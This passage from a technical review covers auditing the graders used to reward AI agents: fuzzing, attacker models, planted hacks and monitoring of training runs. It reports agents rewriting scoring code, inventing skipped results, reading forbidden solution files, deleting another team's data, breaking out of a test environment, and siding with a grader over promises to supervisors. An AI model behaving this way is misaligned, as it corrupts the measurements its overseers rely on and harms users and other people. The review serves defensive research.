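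The direction of a grader's errors may help predict what will go wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute the true reward exactly, because their models had to explain decisions made by known rules. Before training, they measured each grader's *selection error*, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. One grader checked only that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. It had a selection error of 0.21 and scored too high, because it did not penalise irrelevant facts. During training, the model began to cite eight facts where three mattered. The grader's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With the exact reward, true quality rose to 0.87.

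A second grader checked only the decision and had a selection error of 0.50, no better than chance. Training with it did little harm, but the model learned almost nothing because nearly every output already had the right decision, so all outputs in a group got the same reward in 137 of 150 steps. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the type of failure but not how much damage it would do. All this evidence comes from small models and one kind of task.

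### Metrics and reward models as separate fields

Evaluation metrics and reward models both take an output and return a score. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers have nonetheless studied them separately and repeated each other's mistakes. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

Gehrmann tested a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters on a benchmark that measures how well reward models predict which of two translations people preferred. The benchmark's makers had concluded that difficult translations call for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing translation metric. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German, it scored 68%, compared with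 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for the best reward model. It was much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the result supports trying old metrics as baselines more than replacing reward models with them.

The separation also makes useful earlier work easy to miss. Before learned reward models became common, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics that count words shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce words that matched the reference, but their sentences were not fluent. Researchers had little reason to expect this from the metrics' record in evaluation, because the systems being evaluated had not been trained to raise their scores on those metrics.

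### Distances between reward functions

Reward-distance measures compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. They are unaffected by changes that leave the best policy the same, such as doubling every reward. Another such change is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state.

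Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. For an agent that receives one score for its finished output, removing the shaping just means subtracting the average score for each prompt.

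The true reward lost by fully optimising the proxy is at most a constant times the EPIC distance. But the constant grows when the sample rarely includes behaviour that the optimised policy would use. In the rare-exploit example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.988 and the distance is only 0.08, yet best-of-n with 10,000 draws almost always returns the exploit.

STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. It removes shaping and differences that can't matter in that environment, rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC lacks this property because it can give a nonzero distance between rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.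 STARC distances also give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance means that some policy change that looks good under the proxy would greatly reduce the true reward.

EPIC and STARC both need a true reward that someone can compute for any sampled behaviour. EPIC also needs a sample that covers the relevant behaviour, and STARC needs a model of the environment. A developer has all of these in a simulated task, or when comparing a cheap grader with an expensive one. When the true objective is people's considered judgement of long pieces of agent work, the developer still has to label samples.

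### Errors that a later policy will make

A labelled sample of the current policy's outputs shows only the grader errors that those outputs trigger. Zhou and colleagues compared models on maths problems that each model sometimes got wrong, and found that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot than the self-contradictions typical of weaker models. Huang and colleagues found the opposite error in answer checkers, which rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

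These comparisons are between different models, so they only suggest what happens as one model improves during training. Even an accurate measurement of how often the initial policy exploits the grader may not predict how soon exploits will become common. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the grader. A policy that exploited the grader more often before training did not necessarily reach onset earlier, because onset also depended on other parts of the training set-up.

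## Searching for exploits that random samples miss

A labelled random sample shows a grader's common errors, but a training run involves enough graded outputs to expose rare ones too. The second half of the audit puts optimisation pressure on the grader before training does. The steps, roughly in increasing order of resources needed, are to run agents that do no work, relabel the highest-scoring outputs, fuzz the grader with altered inputs, give a model a budget to attack it, and compare it with a stricter grader. The final step is to fix the flaws found and repeat the process.

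### Agents that do no work

A developer can start by testing the grader with agents that don't attempt the task. One submits nothing, another returns the starting files unchanged, and a third submits files with the right names and format but no real content. If any of them passes a task, the grader isn't checking the work, unless the right response was to change nothing.

This step takes a few grading runs per task and needs no labels. It would have exposed the judges that accepted empty outputs in the training runs described earlier. It would also have exposed a checker described in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). The task was to train and evaluate a model in five steps, but the checker only looked for a model file and three numbers in a report. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

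Running an agent that does nothing also tests whether cheating detectors raise false alarms. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve machine-learning models and compared the score from each agent's workspace with a trusted score. Their do-nothing agent set off no false alarms in 960 runs. But the two scores differed in 11 of its 240 runs in the unprotected setting, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

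If all these agents fail, the developer learns only that a submission needs some content to pass. The lazy import check from the opening example is a real edit, so this step would not find it.

### The highest-scoring outputs

An exploit that outscores honest work will be among the highest-scoring outputs. To look for one, the developer draws, say, 10,000 outputs for comparable tasks from the starting policy and splits them into groups of 10, then 100, then 1,000. Picking the highest-scoring output in each group imitates best-of-n at increasing n. Someone then labels the true quality of a sample of these winners at each group size. If the winners' scores keep rising with group size while their true quality stalls or falls, the grader isn't safe to optimise that far.

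Labelling only the winners is much more efficient than labelling outputs at random. With the 1-in-1,000 exploit from the earlier example, the 100 winners from groups of 100 would include nine or ten exploits on average, whereas 100 random outputs would probably include none. If all 100 winners are honest, and the exploit would always have won its group, then none of the 10,000 outputs contained it, so its frequency is probably below 3 in 10,000. At two minutes per label, labelling the 100 winners takes just over three hours, compared with more than 300 hours for all 10,000 outputs.

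A pass/fail grader gives every passing output the same top score, so the labeller has to sample from all of them, preferably on tasks that the agent rarely solves. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan relabelled patches from a public set of 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks, which a developer had selected for training because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches and the corresponding official fixes on inputs written by a language model. On inputs that the task description covers, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix. Models, not people, reviewed these differences. The first judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, and adding a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

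The result depends heavily on the rule for calling a passing output wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were wrong, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits examined different models and attempts. Rajan also treats 0.9% as a lower bound, because it counts only patches that failed both an executed comparison and three reviews by models.

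Finding that the highest-scoring outputs don't exploit the metric gives little evidence about whether later policies will, because their outputs will differ. However, Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much this matters in training.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and looking for wrong behaviour. Xin's audit, described in the previous section, fuzzed answer checkers mainly with rewritten correct answers. A developer looking for exploits also alters outputs in ways known to make them wrong, so these tests don't need a labeller either.

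In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote pairs of graders for three kinds of output: arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests that an agent sends to other software) and short Python functions. One grader in each pair was strict, and the other had deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in the text or checking that a tool call had the required fields without checking their contents. Over ten runs, the strict graders accepted no wrong outputs, while the buggy ones accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong functions.

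Ray planted the bugs and chose alterations that would trigger them, so the experiment is more useful for showing which repairs matter than for estimating how bad real graders are. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values of the arguments, which cut the rate from 75% to 37%. For code, refusing to count printed text as a correct result cut it from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

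Ray then ran a simple search guided only by the grader's reward. With the buggy arithmetic grader, the average reward reached 0.97, although the strict grader accepted only 15% of the outputs. When the strict grader supplied the reward, both figures were 76%. A blind search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. But its candidates came from a fixed pool with many altered answers, so an ordinary policy would probably need many more attempts.

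Three existing open-source graders gave more informative results:

- Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer.
- A grader based on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted none of the 60. Ray sees a cost in its strictness, because it accepted 40 of 100 outputs where Math-Verify accepted 50. But the ten it no longer accepted were exactly the ten errors, and it accepted all 40 correct answers. It failed to parse 24 outputs, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that this test did not include.
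- A checker called jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

A fuzzing report should therefore include correct outputs as well as wrong ones and count parsing failures separately, as Xin did with crashes.

Fuzzing also works on the files that an agent produces. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and made them wrong in 780 ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted outputs that were off by more than the stated precision, and one ignored most of the file. An attacking agent with an hour for each task finished four of these five tasks and found nothing in them. Attackers look for shortcuts, whereas fuzzing also reveals loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads.

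*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites two more cases. The graders released with MathConstruct, a benchmark in which models build mathematical objects, accepted all 127 invalid objects that an auditor could test on them. The official grader of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, missed 16.9% of the faults that another audit had demonstrated.

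Ray's experiments needed no graphics processor or cloud service, so fuzzing mainly requires time to design the alterations. If it finds no exploits, there may still be some that depend on kinds of alteration nobody thought to try.

### Paying a model to attack the grader

A model instructed to write wrong outputs that the grader accepts can find exploits that the starting policy would hardly ever produce. Rajan used such a model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. For each task, the model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch beside the official fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently. One exploit skips its own change while either of two particular tests is running, and another works only for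 the file names used in the tests.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the fix | Tasks where the difference shows on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be a valid solution.

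The figure of about 28.5% for the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a wrong patch also comes from Rajan's study. Zhang cites Rajan for a range of 25 to 28.5% across two code-training benchmarks. The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, or 14 of the 49 tasks. Rajan later compared the patches with the official fixes and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the only passing "exploits" were the official fix itself. The corrected rate for the same attacker is 22.4%, or 11 of 49. This mistake is easy to make because the shortest patch that passes is often the right one for a small bug. It is especially easy when the attacker hasn't seen the fix. Without seeing it, 28 of the 91 passing patches matched the official fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker had seen it.

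Three runs of the stronger attacker and the comparisons with the official fix cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 30 cents per task. This is far less than the roughly $2,400 of computing a task may use during training.

Larger searches have found similar weaknesses in command-line tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes more than 40,000 attempts to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, which confirmed exploits in 331 of them. Two related papers report the same number of successful hacks, 3,632, but count 323 and 409 affected tasks, so the share affected is roughly between one in six and just over one in five. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which gives the higher count, also found exploits on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

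An attack may find nothing because the attacker is too weak. Sonnet 4 found exploits on 11 of Rajan's tasks. Sonnet 5.5 found them on 28 or 29 in each of three runs and on 35 in total, so even a strong attacker misses some in a single run. Success can also depend on access. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version, Rajan's attacker succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks, and only when it could read the grader. An attack's result therefore means little without knowing which model attacked, how many attempts it made and what it could see.

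Leaderboard scores can't replace these checks. Across 134 published submissions, pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means. Most of the gap on hackable tasks exists because a model can only hack a task that it can pass, so the gap is weak evidence of widespread cheating.

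### A stricter grader for comparison

A developer can run a second, stricter grader on the outputs from the earlier steps and inspect the cases where the two graders disagree. For code, the stricter grader can be a larger test suite or a direct comparison with the official fix. Zhang's audit of Python exercises, described in the previous section, used this method, and its results predicted well where training would reward wrong code. Running the stricter grader takes little work once it exists, so the developer can compare far more outputs than anyone could label.

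The stricter grader is also an imperfect measure of the true objective. In about half of the disagreements that Zhang examined, the code was not wrong. In 15 of Rajan's cases, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the official fix did. If both graders make the same mistake, comparing them does not reveal it.

Stricter tests also aren't always the best way to detect exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the tests. A language-model judge caught the clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. A judge can recognise a hard-coded answer by reading the code, but it is less likely to notice an error such as the lazy import check, which looks like honest work. Developers therefore have reason to use both a judge and stricter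 tests.

### Repair and repeat

Each confirmed exploit needs a repaired test that rejects it and still accepts correct work. The developer has to run the new test on both the exploit and the official fix, because judging a repair without running it is unreliable. In Rajan's first attempt to repair eight hackable tasks, a language-model judge classified seven as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Many of the new tests rejected the official fix. Two faults in Rajan's pipeline also went unnoticed at first. In one, a script applied only part of a patch and then ran the tests anyway.

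Rajan later checked every repair this way and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data. Each run of the original repair loop cost between $2 and $6 in model fees. Human time costs much more. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found exploits on 23.

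Attacks need to be repeated because a task can have several independent weaknesses. On one command-line task, attackers got past the grader in three separate ways, using fake packages, processes and programs, so fixing one weakness would have left two open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the cycle of attack and repair. One model attacks, another repairs the grader, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, the loop cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it cut the rate for known exploits only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench tasks all have the same form, so one repair can protect many of them, while Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests.

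The model that searches for exploits can be weaker than the policy if it has other advantages. Repairs made with Gemini 3 Flash, which could read the grader, cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench from 39% to 17%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* gives the weaker model more computation instead. According to Rajan, this lowered Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, which is still far too high for a grader used as a reward.

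### Long tasks, networks and graders within reach

Agents have more ways to mislead a grader than models that only write an answer. In a 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, explains that agents that can run code can act on their surroundings very flexibly, which gives them many unintended ways to complete a task. It cites METR, an AI evaluator that saw models edit tests or scoring code and find existing answers. Another evaluator, Scale AI, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

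NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the agent broke an explicit rule or knew that a solution was unwanted. In either case, the score no longer measures what the evaluator meant to measure. The definition also suits rewards, because training reinforces an unintended solution whether or not the agent knew it was unwanted.

An agent on a long task can skip a step and invent its result. This was the most common exploit in Thaman's benchmark when it used chains of up to seven tasks, each of which needs the output of the one before. A grader that checks only the final file will miss the invention, so Thaman's grader recomputes the earlier results and rejects any that were invented.

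Long tasks also leave room for side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* mentions a grader for office tasks that, according to someone who read its source code, would pass an agent that deleted unrelated records along with the requested one. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare every change the agent made with the changes it should have made.

The most direct weakness is a grader inside the agent's workspace. Atinafu and Cohen let small language models edit all the files in such a workspace and asked them to improve a score. In half of the runs, the agent changed the code that calculated the score. This figure includes changes made for any purpose. The runs were also split equally between two agent designs, so one design may have changed the code every time and the other never. Scoring with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace protected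 the score but increased the median running time by 25 to 31%. A scripted attacker could still train on the test data unless the workspace also blocked access to it.

Thaman measured how much such protection helps. The benchmark tested 13 models on tasks such as data processing and log analysis, with shortcuts that an agent might find by exploring. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hardening the environment, for instance by removing the grader's internal files, cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. One model that had copied the answers from such a file solved the task honestly once the file was gone. But some models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also warns that models may cheat more severely when they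 are stuck or can't use an easier route. The developer should therefore repeat the attack on the hardest tasks after closing a shortcut.

Agents with network access can also look for exploits outside their workspace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules about what they could attack. Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in 7.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, with the other three in between, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The models searched for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such figures as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that read the records may have missed cases. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*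 (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Planted hacks

An auditor who looks for cheating in an agent's records usually has to rely on a judge that may miss it. With a planted hack, the designer avoids this problem by adding a shortcut to the task and recording every use of it. Roth, Efroni and others first applied the method to text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026).

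*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends this approach to 89 command-line tasks. The reference solution and the tests are in a folder the agent can open, and a monitor logs any access. A script can add the same trap to any task in the Harbor format. Testing five models with five sets of instructions produced 2,225 recorded attempts and cost about $2,500.

Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol used the folder on 34.5% of tasks. A general warning that the environment might contain a vulnerability reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general one, and was still 16.3% when the instructions explicitly forbade reading the folder. On one task, GLM-5.2 got around that ban by running the files instead of reading them. The general warning is the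 most realistic case, because a developer can't warn specifically about an exploit that nobody has found.

The rates without a warning need careful interpretation, because an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to read the files in the folder. Roth and colleagues say that a note there told agents not to explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the files, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, but the score is still invalid by NIST's definition.

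The method counts only the hacks that the designer planted, so its rates are lower bounds on all cheating. It measures the agent's behaviour and can't find unknown weaknesses in the grader. It is useful for checking a monitor, though, because the developer knows which runs the monitor should flag.

### Why a low cheating rate does not clear a grader

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes current reward-hacking rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The tracker gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and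 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

The 0.8% rate measures the model's behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios, not which wrong outputs another grader accepts, so it doesn't show that the grader is safe to use with that model. A model can write the lazy import check without trying to cheat, and training will still reinforce it.

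A low average cheating rate can also hide a specific weakness. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others. A model's rank can also change between tests. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their own benchmark and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. GLM-5.2 cheated most often on their benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench. On *EvilGenie*, none of the four cheated on more than 2% of tasks.

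Training then changes how often a model cheats. In a run that grades 128,000 outputs, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat about 1,000 times even if that rate never rose, and each successful cheat would earn a reward. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

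The rate of cheating can also change without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A system whose agents share their attempts therefore needs its own test, even if each agent rarely cheats alone.

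### Reward, repair or evaluation only

The decision depends mainly on whether one wrong behaviour can earn full reward on many tasks, and whether the policy could find it. If an exploit works on only one task, the damage is limited and the developer can drop that task, but an exploit that works on every task is a reason to stop, even if it is rare. No experiment has established exact cut-offs, so the table sorts audit results by type of weakness.

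| Result of the audit | Decision |
|---|---|
| No step finds an exploit, and the attacker was at least as capable as the policy and could read the grader | Use as reward, with checks during the run |
| The errors are random, or each accepted wrong output works on only one task and few tasks are affected | Use as reward after dropping or repairing the worst tasks |
| An agent that does no work passes | Repair first, even for evaluation |
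| The agent can read the answers or change the grader | Repair first, even for evaluation |
| One trick earns as much as correct work on many tasks | Repair first, then attack again |
| New exploits still turn up after several rounds of repair | Keep for evaluation only, and have someone check a sample of the passing outputs |
| Labellers can judge ordinary outputs but not the highest-scoring ones | Keep for evaluation only |

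## Checking and correcting the run while it optimises

As training changes the policy, the grader's error rates move away from those an audit measured beforehand. A developer therefore needs to keep measuring true quality during the run, using information the reward doesn't already contain, and to decide in advance what will stop the run.

### How a grader's errors grow

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a grader's errors throughout training. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for answering one question, such as naming the main side effect of a drug. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that the judge credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one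 (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to answers to 300 test questions, but the panel's verdicts never affected training.

At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

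The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so the total number of wrong credits was growing as well as this share. The share was therefore not rising only because the model was running out of real improvements to make. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

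An audit of the untrained model's answers found that the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. The judge gave credit when an answer met a criterion only in part, implied a claim without stating it, or addressed the right topic but missed the specific point. The proportions of these mistakes hardly changed during training, so an audit before training could have shown what kinds of errors to expect, although the 10.3% figure could not show how the errors would grow.

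The drift can be faster if the reward depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. They regard drift as a hypothesis for checkers with a fixed answer key.

The time a policy takes to find an error also varies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that plants biases in a judge to study when a policy exploits them during training. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment with eight planted biases, the policy began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A clean check early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the policy won't exploit an error later.

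### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, measured this tendency at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

To test whether the model puts the grader's preferences first, researchers fine-tuned two copies of each saved version on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain Python style, while the user, or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the other one.

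Later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference between copies stayed small throughout. The effect extended to honesty in a test where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version.

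These results come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs themselves, so the study doesn't show that the model had found errors in its real grader. But a policy that acts on such beliefs could change its behaviour as soon as it learns something new about the grader, rather than gradually through trial and error. It could also do well on an independent evaluation by guessing what that evaluation rewards. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for this tendency during training, not only after deployment.

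### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues divide a policy's outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors (wrong outputs that the grader accepts) and rejected outputs. Let p be the share of all outputs that the grader accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the grader accepts every correct output, then

share of outputs that are correct = p × (1 − q).

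Suppose p is 60% and q is 10%, so 54% of outputs are correct. If training raises p to 80% and q to 20%, the correct share rises to 64%, so the model has improved even though q has doubled. If q reaches 40% instead, the correct share falls to 48% while the reward rises by 20 points. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of growth of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of growth of p).

Two mechanisms affect q. Each update reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. Learning to produce correct outputs can also make accepted errors more or less likely, depending on how the model represents both. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so an early improvement doesn't show that a run is safe to continue.

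Nobody can tell from the record of a training run alone which of these is happening. Suppose tasks A and B have the same prompts, grader and starting policy, but every output the grader accepts is correct in A, while some are wrong in B. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so if both runs make the same random choices, they produce the same outputs, rewards and updates, and their records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give the same answer for both tasks, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

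Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find them. If task B's labels were swapped, so that its accepted errors counted as correct and its correct outputs counted as errors, the record would be the same. A rule that adjusts training from the record alone would make the same adjustment after the swap, but with the opposite effect, so no such rule can guarantee to reduce errors without also reducing correct outputs.

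Moya and colleagues assume a fixed grader, fixed prompts, no false negatives and perfectly smooth updates. Their impossibility result still holds if the grader also rejects some correct outputs. The more important assumption is that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the grader's verdicts. Someone who reads the lazy import check and knows what the property should do can see that it is wrong. The result therefore applies to monitoring based on reward or divergence curves, but not to a reader who understands the task.

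Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that needs no labels. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In four runs, this gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and pointed to a stopping step within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward never indicated a good time to stop. The signal does use the rubric's text, which contains information about the task. Each of the four configurations was run only once, and nothing guarantees that the signal will work elsewhere.

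Correctness labels from outside the run add information that the run's record lacks. Each label says whether an output is correct, which rules out every version of the task where the opposite is true. Moya and colleagues use such labels to make known errors less likely. Before making this change, they remove any part of it that would affect how fast the acceptance rate grows, so the probability the errors lose goes to correct outputs.

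The researchers tested this correction on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers labelled every accepted output, and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter. The task had a single known error, which they had taught the model beforehand, and every label was accurate.

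### A procedure for the run

1. Before training, set aside an independent evaluation. It should use tasks that training never touches and a grader that shares neither the reward's code or model nor its written criteria.
2. At regular intervals, for example every 25 steps, plot its score beside the reward. Also plot the length of outputs and the share that are unfinished.
3. At the same checks, label a random sample of accepted outputs and calculate q and p × (1 − q). Label some rejected outputs too if the grader is known to reject correct work.
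4. Write down before the run which results will stop it.
5. After a stop, return to a version from before the decline, repair the grader and continue from there. Score the version finally chosen on items that played no part in the stopping decision.

Checks on the run need different written criteria from the training rubric, because a better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare a medical model trained with a strong judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

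A stopping rule also has to allow for noise in the labels. Suppose that between two checks p rises from 70% to 80% and q from 5% to 20%, so the correct share falls from 66.5% to 64%. With 200 labels at each check, this 2.5-point fall has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be noise. The 15-point rise in q has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is too large to be explained by label noise. A rise in q therefore gives an earlier warning than a fall in the correct share.

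Repeated checks produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that chance to under 5%, but delays stopping by one check. A reasonable rule might be to stop if the independent score has not improved for three checks while the reward has risen, or if q exceeds 15% at two checks in a row. The right limits depend on how much harm a wrong output does.

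### Finding hacks in long transcripts

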